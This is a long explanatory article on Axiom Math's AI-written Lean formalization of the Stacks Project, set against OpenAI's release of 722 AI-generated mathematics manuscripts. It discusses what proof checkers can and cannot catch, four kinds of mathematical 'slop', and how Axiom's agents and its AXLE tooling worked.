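# Axiom Math's verified foundation for mathematics and the problem of AI slop

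## Axiom's proposal and how Lean works

Axiom Math is a startup in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI systems for writing mathematical proofs a computer can check. On 4 November 2026 it released a translation of the Stacks Project into Lean, a language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are written as programs. The Stacks Project is an open online reference on algebraic geometry (roughly, the study of the shapes that equations describe), which the Columbia mathematician Johan de Jong began in 2005. The original is written in prose and formulas, while Axiom's version is about 16 million lines of code. AI agents wrote the code. These are models that work through a long task in many steps, using tools such as Lean itself and a shared store of code. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom Math described the result as the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized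 mathematics ever built.

Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, explained the project's purpose to the news site TechCrunch, arguing that AI agents will need a well-built, reusable body of knowledge to avoid producing slop, meaning machine-made work turned out in bulk with too little care. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* also reported Hong's warning that agents find it very hard to get any further if they start from bad engineering choices, which Hong called a "slop drop". Ashvin Swaminathan, a member of Axiom's technical staff, described the Lean code as "the substrate that agents can build upon". The concern was already familiar because OpenAI had released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once a month earlier.

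Hong left a Stanford doctoral programme in mathematics and founded the company in March 2025. It emerged that October with $64 million at a $300 million valuation. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) describes its aim as building an "AI mathematician". In March 2026, with about 20 employees, it raised another $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* explains how its main system, AxiomProver, works. A researcher supplies a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker goes over every step. AxiomProver has a perfect score on the December 2025 Putnam, an annual competition for the best college mathematicians, though the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, credits it with solving 8 of the 12 problems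 during the competition. The company has since moved to research. It released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, a week before the Stacks Project.

### What a proof assistant does

A proof is an argument that shows why a claim must hold in every case. Anyone can add a few pairs of even numbers and get an even number each time, but a proof shows why this happens for every pair. Short proofs are easy to check, but referees may be unable to verify long ones. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, and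 Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. A person or an AI system first writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013 while at Microsoft Research, is now the most widely used proof assistant. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and computing. Programming languages sort data into types, such as "whole number" or "piece of text". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement as a program that produces something of that type. Checking a proof is then like checking that a program returns the right type of data, which computers do very reliably.

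Here is a complete piece of Lean, covering the fact about even numbers:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven`. A natural number n is even if there exists some k with n = 2k. The next two lines are the statement that, for any natural numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` refer to the assumptions that m and n are even. Everything after `by` is the proof. Since m and n are even, m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

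Commands like `omega` are conveniences that generate a fully detailed proof, which a small core of Lean called the kernel then checks. As long as the kernel is sound, even a badly written `omega` can't get a false theorem accepted. This is also why it isn't circular to have a computer check an AI's work. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, AI models are statistical, while the kernel applies the rules of logic literally and rejects any proof that breaks them.

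If the three lines of proof are replaced with the single word `sorry`, Lean still accepts the file, with a warning, and later theorems can use `even_add_even` as though someone had proved it. This lets mathematicians write down all the statements of a long argument before filling in the proofs, or explore what would follow from a conjecture. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which, before its proof in November 2026, was stated precisely in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof, so that anyone could rigorously formalize results that depend on it. Any result that uses a theorem with a `sorry` has the same gap, which Lean can trace, and a finished formalization contains no `sorry`.

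A tidier way to leave something unproved is to add it to the assumptions, next to `hm` and `hn`. The proof is then complete, but it proves a conditional statement. Published results often have essentially this form. On 29 November 2026, Axiom Math posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of related functions. The Lean code covers the deduction of the main theorems from three results in the literature, but not the three results themselves. Several entries in Axiom Math's publication list carry a similar qualification, that AxiomProver verified the result "assuming existing literature".

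The reason is usually that the relevant literature doesn't exist in Lean yet. Mathematics that has been written in Lean is kept in libraries, which are organized collections of definitions, theorems and lemmas (results proved mainly as steps towards other results). A new file can import a library with a line of code and use its contents without proving the results again. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which volunteers began in 2017. It now has about two million lines, all reviewed by human maintainers. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* describes Mathlib as an effort to build one unified library, so that a ring in number theory is the same object as a ring in geometry.

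Mathlib covers many subjects, but unevenly. It is strong in algebra, for instance, and has large gaps in differential geometry. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that when the team began formalizing the conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, Mathlib lacked much of the geometric analysis the proof needs. Swaminathan told TechCrunch that a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics covers algebraic geometry. A modern proof in that field may depend on a long chain of earlier theorems, so a researcher who wanted to check new work in Lean had to either formalize the chain first or take it on trust.

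Formalization, the rewriting of ordinary mathematics as Lean code, was slow work for experts until recently. In autoformalization, an AI system does this work. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, autoformalization began to work well only in 2026. Within months, Anthropic's model Claude had written a full Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers. The system extracts the definitions and results from a paper's PDF and arranges them in a graph of their dependencies. Separate agents then translate the statements, check that the translations preserve the original meaning, look for existing library results to reuse, construct the proofs, shorten them, and combine everything into one project. The researchers corrected the output by hand before releasing it.

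### The argument in four premises

Hong and Swaminathan made their case in interview remarks, and the company's own pages fill in some of the rest. Laid out in steps, it comes to this:

1. A proof that Lean accepts is correct.
2. The Lean code means what the source text means.
3. AI agents can build further work on the library.
4. The method carries over from mathematics to software and science.

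Therefore, work that agents build in this way will not be slop.

Call the premises correctness, faithfulness, reuse and transfer. They are separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

Axiom openly asserts correctness. In its announcement, it argues that formal verification is essential because AI systems are starting to produce mathematical arguments far faster than people can inspect them. In an earlier essay, quoted by alex.shkotin (2026) in the forum post *Building the Reasoning Engine at Axiom*, the company went further and declared that whenever a proof resists formalization, the human source turns out to be wrong. That is too strong, since the library may simply lack a piece, but it is partly right. While formalizing a published proof in group theory, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof relied on, though other proofs of the theorem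 survive. In some cases, a Lean check is the only confirmation anyone has. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and announced on 20 November, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could read through. The Lean FRO confirmed it by running the checker and declared "full confidence" the next day.

The argument depends on faithfulness, a premise that Axiom's people mostly leave unstated. Hong came near it when she told TechCrunch that the definitions should not "fight with each other", but that is consistency, and consistent definitions can still differ from the book. If we change `2 * k` to `3 * k` in the first line of the even-number example, every other line still compiles. Lean then correctly certifies that the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three, but under a name that every reader and agent will take to mean something else.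 No checker can catch this, because nothing in the code records what mathematicians mean by "even". SLMath's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, which describes a research programme planned for 2027, says that the mathematical correctness of a definition is not automatically verifiable and that human experts must check it.

Axiom evidently knows this, since its project site, *Stacks Project in Lean*, divides the library in two. `StacksCore` holds code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards. `StacksFrontier` holds code that AI agents wrote and no one has yet reviewed that way. Lean checks every proof in both, and Axiom asks volunteers to help move code from `StacksFrontier` to `StacksCore`. So Axiom vouches for the correctness of every proof, but for human-checked faithfulness to the original text only in `StacksCore`. Axiom is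 less careful in its announcement, which presents "the full mathematical development of the Stacks Project" as a machine-checked library. That description is accurate only if the unreviewed code is faithful too. Each Lean declaration carries a tag that points to the matching passage in the Stacks Project, which makes it easier for a person to compare the two.

Hong and Swaminathan talk most about reuse. Swaminathan said agents can read the code, understand it and build new infrastructure on top of it, and the announcement refers to "clean abstractions, stable interfaces". Terence Tao, the Fields medallist, has likewise said that the more formalized proofs you have, the more you can make. But code can be correct and still be hard to build on. Three weeks before the Stacks release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal artifact is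 not worth much if nobody uses it. All seven are experienced formalizers, and they could point to an AI-written formalization of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, produced by the startup Math, Inc. The mathematicians already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up.

Axiom also states a belief that its work will transfer beyond mathematics. "We believe that mathematics is the domain where you start building these things," Swaminathan said, calling it a transferable skill. Investors have paid for this premise more than for the others. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) presents the March funding round as a bet on "verified AI" and barely mentions theorems, and Hong said that month that code verification was "probably the next frontier". The premise depends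 on someone being able to state precisely what a program should do. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that this is always possible in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Axiom's agents had the Stacks Project to translate, but most software has no comparable text to work from.

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Hong reportedly claims that agents need a good library to avoid slop, but the conclusion requires that a good library be enough to prevent it. An agent can import a flawless library and still write a careless definition on top of it, so the new work would have to pass the same tests as the library.

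Work that passes those tests would also have to be free of slop, and whether it is depends on what "slop" means. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, an article about Lean that has nothing to do with Axiom, says that because Lean verifies proofs, researchers can trust AI-written lemmas without worrying about hallucinations or "slop". That holds if slop means false mathematics. But in the same article, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but interests no one. Lean will also accept any amount of bad engineering, which is what Hong's "slop drop" was about.

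## What counts as slop in mathematics

Mathematicians who call something slop don't always mean the same thing. Some mean that it's wrong, while others would grant every theorem in a paper and still throw it away. There are at least four kinds of slop:

- False work makes a claim that doesn't hold, or gives a proof that doesn't establish it. Example: a paper concludes that every odd number above 1 is prime, after checking 3, 5 and 7.
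- Unfaithful work has a formal version that proves something other than what the text claims. Example: a paper claims that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2, but its Lean theorem says only that there are infinitely many primes.
- Unreadable work may be correct, but people who know the subject can't follow it. Example: a sixty-page proof relies on terms it never defines and gives no hint of which steps matter.
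- Unusable work is true, but nobody can build on it. Example: a Lean file invents its own definition of a prime, so the library's theorems about primes don't apply to it.

A paper can have any of these faults without the others, except that a paper with no Lean code can't be unfaithful in this sense. Unreadable and unusable work are the easiest to confuse, but a mathematician can cite a theorem without understanding its proof, and an AI agent may be able to use code that no person would want to read. Conversely, the file with its private definition of a prime might be easy to read.

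To call a paper slop is to accuse someone of carelessness, so a critic needs evidence of the carelessness as well as of a fault in the paper. A fault alone doesn't prove carelessness, since careful mathematicians also make sign errors and some great papers are very hard to read.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The biggest test case so far is a collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems to GitHub, a site for sharing code. An unreleased internal model produced them. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 "families", and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that each can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.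 The number of separate advances is therefore closer to 372 than to 722.

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published about one family for every eleven problems. The model may have solved more, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average probably leaves out the thousands of failed attempts.

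Engadget reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry.

Three hours is very little for a research paper, but it doesn't show carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the release in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the model spent much of its effort checking its own work. How much care OpenAI took with the model's answers before publishing them is more relevant.

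False work turned up almost immediately. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke the argument of one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from the first. At least one dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to thezvi, none of them had a Lean proof.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation, so some had much smaller problems than others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the one behind the withdrawals.

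The 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection, which is a low rate but covers only what came to light in the first couple of days. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably appear. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mowshowitz counters that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more by now if the checking had been poor. He wrote this soon after the release, but it has held up fairly well, as Infobae still counted only three withdrawals on 29 November. The argument is much weaker for manuscripts that hardly anyone has managed to read.

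A Lean proof would settle the matter for any particular result, provided that the code says what the manuscript says. How many of the results have one depends on what you count:

- The repository's own figure is about 42% of principal results, which Infobae was still giving on 29 November. If each family has one principal result, that's about 156 of the 372.
- Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a guide to the parts of the release nearest to computer science, marks the families that had Lean code on 7 October. A family of several papers gets a single mark, even if the code covers only one of them.
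- A company representative said that about 50% of the results had come out without full verification, as Fakti.bg reported in October. "Full verification" may include checks other than Lean.

Reports have also given figures of 127 problems and about 45%. Since 127 is 34% of 372, these can't both be counts of the same thing on the same day. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formalizations, so a figure without a date is of little use. By all of these counts, OpenAI released roughly half or more of the results without a machine-checked proof. Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians already were of AI.

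In OpenAI's defence, it didn't hide any of this. It called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and it warned in its introduction to the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

It is harder to say how much of the release is unfaithful. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced in September, had already shown that the statements in a paper can differ from those in its Lean code. Finding such mismatches requires comparing the two statement by statement, and nobody appears to have done that for the whole October collection.

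Complaints about unreadable work have the most support. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their own favourite problems. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

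The collection was also hard to navigate. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that just going through the abstracts was overwhelming, and OpenAI's own guide to the material is about 40 pages long. The company did have a person edit the write-up of the zeta function result to make it easier to read, which suggests it knew the model's prose needed work.

It will take longer to find out whether the results are usable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reported that seven struck him as relevant and only one had a Lean proof. But one expert's lack of interest is weak evidence that nobody can build on the other 23. Some of the theorems are clearly usable in the ordinary sense that later papers can cite them.

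The Lean code may also be hard to build on, a problem Lean users have been debating under the name "sloplib". Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard two weeks after the release concluded that subject experts should guide the building and upkeep of reusable formal libraries. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for connected, curated repositories of mathematics, and a folder of 722 manuscripts falls far short of that.

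### Slopocalypse or milestone

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, called the release a "slopocalypse" and complained that it was sloppy at every level, starting with how it was organized. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

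The enthusiasts had good reasons. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros where the real part is greater than 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing higher up the plane. OpenAI's model excluded them wherever the real part is above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich said that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, "no questions asked".

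Another manuscript concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that takes up much of the world's computing. It shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows no faster than about n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which broke the world record by an enormous margin. The new method isn't practical yet, but neither were the previous record-holding methods. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes solution.

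The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the word "slop". One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of efficient approximation that Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving for as long as they had known each other. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Aaronson predicted that people who refuse to be impressed by AI would dismiss the solutions as "AI slop" or decide the problems had never been real mathematics.

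Aaronson is right about anyone who uses the word "slop" to avoid admitting that the model solved hard problems. But Bauerschmidt was complaining about the writing, and the importance of the theorem doesn't answer that complaint. A single manuscript can contain a Fields Medal-worthy result and explain it terribly, and the enthusiasts were mostly talking about the result while the critics were mostly talking about the explanation.

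Some opponents were concerned with who should direct mathematics, and would have objected even if every manuscript had been correct and beautifully written. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a US-based group of reportedly 752 members who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. In a statement the day after the release, AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and that releasing over 700 files at once was a demonstration of power instead of scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

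### What AGMAI asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study gave OpenAI detailed advice on how to do it. AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, and they decided, with its agreement, to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

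AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It begins by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the worry is that such testing will create a two-tier system in which the labs advance faster than everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject. OpenAI went ahead with such testing anyway, defending it in its announcement as a way to speed up the development of tools for science.

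The rest of the advice is for labs that do run these tests. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. For results that nobody understands yet, AGMAI made a longer list of requests, which OpenAI followed in part:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, and write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Uneven quality, with a promise to do better in future releases |
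| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, which keeps old versions public; the company says it is exploring alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | No model name, ten summaries of reasoning, and an average computing cost |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible, and state what remains unformalized | Lean code for about 42% of principal results |
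| Explain how the lab chose the problems, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of roughly 4,000 problems attempted, without a list of the failures |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, with existing nonprofits deciding what to fund | A promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes, with no dates |

Engadget reported that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem, though thezvi quotes a line from the standard prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was open. Sutherland wanted a list of the problems the model had failed to solve, and said outsiders should treat claims about solving problems in one shot as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialized questions, and suggested that the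 model had posed them itself.

These demands are reasonable for anyone who wants to know how capable the model is, but they have less to do with slop. If Lean accepts a proof and the code states the theorem faithfully, the theorem is true regardless of how many other problems the model failed on.

AGMAI's advice on writing bears on slop more directly, because it sets a standard of care. The group accepts that models may not yet write or attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do, but it insists that labs must do the best they can with the models they have, and it says that a first draft is easy to improve substantially with AI. By that standard, a manuscript is slop if another pass with the same model would have fixed it and nobody ran one, but not just because it falls short of a good mathematician's writing. Bauerschmidt's examples probably qualify, since OpenAI has promised better exposition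 next time and doesn't suggest that this is beyond its models.

### What a proof checker can detect

A proof checker by itself can detect only one of the four kinds of slop, false work. If OpenAI had tried to formalize the manuscript with the sign error, Lean would have rejected the step that depended on it, and anyone writing a later paper would have known not to borrow the construction.

Lean does not reject the other kinds. It would accept the code in the example about pairs of primes, as it would the altered definition of "even", because the claim about pairs appears only in the paper. It also accepts a proof that no human can follow, as long as each step is valid. A private definition of a prime is accepted too, because logic does not require anyone to use the library's definition.

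AGMAI asks labs to supply a "challenge file" for a tool called comparator, which checks that a Lean proof establishes exactly the statements listed in the file. A reader can then inspect a short list of statements instead of a huge body of code, but someone still has to decide whether those statements mean what the paper says. If they don't, the paper's main theorem can be false even though Lean accepts the code.

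## What Axiom built: the Stacks Project in Lean

Peter Woit, who found OpenAI's October release sloppy at every level, thinks much more highly of the Stacks Project, the text that Axiom chose to translate. Mehta quotes him as saying there is "nothing else really comparable" to it. Woit likened it to the Bourbaki books, a twentieth-century series that rebuilt mathematics from its foundations.

### How the Stacks Project is organized

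In 2005 Johan de Jong set out to write an accessible introduction to algebraic stacks, which are among the more abstract objects in geometry. Even defining one takes a lot of earlier mathematics, which was scattered across thousands of pages of monographs and seminar notes, many in French. Specialists had never written some of it down. De Jong and hundreds of other contributors added the prerequisites, and the introduction grew into an encyclopedia. It passed 7,000 pages early in the pandemic, according to *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point* (Martineau, 2022).

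De Jong ran the project like open-source software such as the Linux kernel. According to Axiom Math, the editorial rules require every theorem to have a proof, every assumption to be explicit, and every step to point to the earlier results it depends on. Each definition, lemma, proposition and theorem also has a permanent four-character tag. Theorem numbers shift when someone inserts a new lemma before them, but tags stay the same, so citations that use them keep leading to the right place. Because the proofs cite tags, a reader can trace any theorem back to the basic definitions.

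Mathlib has a label for linking its results to these tags. The line `@[stacks TAG]` above a theorem, where `TAG` stands for the four-character tag, records which Stacks Project passage the theorem corresponds to. Axiom uses the same label throughout its library.

### What algebraic geometry studies

Take the equation x² + y² = 1. If x and y can be any real numbers, its solutions form a circle. If they have to be fractions, most points of the circle drop out, but infinitely many remain. One of them is (3/5, 4/5), which gives a right triangle with whole-number sides, since 3² + 4² = 5². Now change the equation to x² + y² = 3. The picture is still a circle, only larger, but it doesn't contain a single point whose coordinates are both fractions. Algebraic geometers want one object that keeps track of an equation over every number system at once, and they build it in layers:

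- A ring is a collection of things that you can add, subtract and multiply, such as the whole numbers. The polynomials in x and y form a ring. If we treat x² + y² as equal to 1, they form a different ring, which describes the circle.
- A sheaf assigns data to every region of a space, in such a way that pieces of data that agree wherever they overlap combine into exactly one larger piece. Temperature maps behave like this. If the maps of two neighbouring regions agree on the overlap, they make one map of the whole area.
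- A scheme is a space with a sheaf of rings on it, assembled from patches that each come from a single ring.
- Cohomology measures what prevents local pieces from fitting together into a whole. You could build any one corner of the endless staircase in an Escher print, but not the entire staircase.
- An algebraic stack is a space that also records the symmetries of its points. Imagine a space with one point for every shape of triangle. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, while a triangle with three different sides has only the trivial one. An ordinary space loses this information and a stack keeps it.

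The subject also has practical uses. Elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations, are used to secure much of internet traffic, and other algebraic curves are the basis of some error-correcting codes.

These layers explain the gap in Lean better than the difficulty of the proofs does. A mathematician who lacks a proof can write `sorry` and carry on, but there is no useful equivalent for a missing definition, which holds up everything that depends on it. Nobody can state a theorem about the cohomology of a scheme in Lean until someone has defined rings, sheaves, schemes and cohomology in compatible forms.

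### Earlier attempts in Lean

Work on the gap goes back to at least 2018, when Kevin Buzzard and two students, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, formalized parts of the Stacks Project in Lean. Ramon Fernández Mir produced a second formalization of schemes the following year. Lau is now one of the four maintainers of Axiom's library.

Progress after that was slow. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Buzzard told a beginner in January that formalization "is much harder than you think". He also mentioned that in December 2023 two doctoral students at Imperial had formalized the bare definition of a stack, the notion de Jong had set out to introduce in 2005.

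The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) also held a workshop where algebraic geometers and Lean experts worked in small groups. AIM reported substantial progress in several areas by the end of the week. But the first project in its report concerned Krull dimension, the field's basic measure of a shape's dimension, which researchers learn as students.

In August 2024, 27 months before Axiom's release, members of the Lean forum were discussing whether AI could formalize the Stacks Project. Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, called it a "stretch goal" for autoformalization, though not an unrealistic one for a group with enough motivation, people and money. Ruben Van de Velde thought people were more likely to write the Lean code themselves.

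### How the agents worked

Axiom has described its method only in outline. Hong and Swaminathan gave TechCrunch most of what is known, and the company's announcement and project site add a little. The process went roughly like this:

1. Axiom trained its own models to be good at mathematics, which Hong said most other verification startups haven't done.
2. One of the company's Lean experts taught the agents a human sense of taste. Hong said they later picked it up on their own.
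3. The team imposed a loose hierarchy on the work. Swaminathan said this stopped well short of dictating what every agent did.
4. The agents found tasks for themselves and worked on them in parallel, translating statements, proving them and fitting the results into a common library.
5. Lean checked the proofs, and people began reviewing the code.

De Jong's organization of the book helps explain how agents could find their own tasks. An agent could presumably look for a tag whose prerequisites were already in Lean and start there. Over two decades, the contributors to the Stacks Project had unintentionally produced a work plan for the agents. An ordinary textbook would be much harder to divide up, because its proofs are full of phrases like "it is well known that", with no reference.

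This is a strength of Axiom's choice of text, but it also limits what we can learn about the agents from the project. Human authors had already decided in what order to develop the subject, which assumptions a theorem needs and which lemmas are worth stating, so the agents didn't have to. An agent that formalizes a new and badly written research paper, or builds up a field with no such reference work, would have to make many of these decisions itself.

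The agents still had plenty to decide. A textbook can just say "sheaf", but Lean allows several reasonable ways to write the definition, and a thousand agents working on different chapters need to use the same one. Choices like this are presumably what Hong meant by taste. Hong admitted that the team had been unsure whether "vibe coding", in which an AI system writes code with little human inspection, could "preserve the beauty of Stacks". Only Hong's word supports the claim that the agents now have taste of their own, and Hong gave TechCrunch no measure of it. Axiom hasn't relied on the agents' taste completely, since it keeps their unreviewed code in a separate part of the library.

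People also did a fair amount of the work. Axiom Math credits 45 contributors on the project site, more than twice the number of people it employed in March. It credits 11 of them for mathematics and most of the others for engineering.

Axiom was more specific about its previous project. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, producing about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, also includes the initial plan they gave the agents. Mehta's article has no comparable figures for the Stacks Project.

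The two releases came eight days apart, and many of the same people worked on both, so the projects probably overlapped, though not necessarily by much. The agents on the earlier project produced about 1.8 million lines a day, and at that rate 16 million lines would take about nine days.

### AXLE

An agent that writes Lean has to run it constantly, because most first attempts at a proof fail. Axiom's agents do this through AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, a service that runs Lean on the company's servers. The company opened it to everyone on 5 March 2026. *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) describes it as a set of tools that Axiom had used in all of its research. AXLE is free, and users don't have to install Lean. They can send code through a web page, from their own programs, or through a connection that lets chat assistants such as Claude call the service.

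Axiom Math's documentation, *AXLE*, groups the tools into those that verify proofs, those that analyse code and those that transform it. The most important is probably `verify_proof`, which compares a proof with a statement fixed in advance. Suppose we ask an agent to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It could send back a file that proves only that 2 + 2 is even, and Lean would accept the file. `verify_proof` would reject it because this isn't the theorem we asked for. Like comparator, though, it can't tell whether we wrote down the right statement.

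Other tools help agents divide the work on a long proof. One agent can sketch the argument and write `sorry` at each hard step. The tool `sorry2lemma` turns these gaps into separate lemmas, which other agents can try to prove, and `merge` combines the finished files.

AXLE has handled more than 500 million requests, which would be about 16 every second if spread evenly over a year. Nearly all of these must come from machines, and according to Axiom Math's *The mathematician's toolbox*, the company's own uses include training its models. The total shows how heavily AI provers depend on trial and error, but it doesn't measure how many theorems they proved, because failed attempts also count as requests.

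Outside users have much less capacity. Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine*, the service's news page, lists a limit of 20 simultaneous requests for registered users and 10 for anonymous ones, with at most 15 minutes per request. That's ample for a single theorem but probably not enough to compile 16 million lines, so anyone who wants to check the whole Stacks library will have to download it and run Lean on their own machines.

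Since July, AXLE's simpler `check` tool has reported a `sorry` or an added axiom as a warning instead of an error. Lean itself also gives a warning for `sorry`, but a user who looks only for errors could mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one.

### Sixteen million lines

The Stacks library has 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,090 for each of the book's 7,654 pages. The figure for the pages that the agents translated must be higher, because Mathlib already contained some of the material, and some exercises, examples and remarks aren't in Lean yet. The library is about seven times as long as Mathlib, which has about 2.2 million lines according to Leonardo de Moura's slides, *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science*.

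Some of this length is unavoidable because, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, a proof written for people skips obvious steps that Lean requires. But coding style also affects length. Using de Moura's figure of 270,000 theorems, Mathlib has about 8 lines per theorem. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and 30,300 theorems, or about 430 lines per theorem. The comparison is rough, because the two projects may count theorems differently and Mathlib's lines include definitions too. Still, Mathlib's reviewers push contributors towards short proofs that reuse existing lemmas, while an agent whose proofs only have to pass Lean's checks is under no such pressure. If five agents prove the same fact in five places, four of those proofs make the library longer without adding any mathematics.

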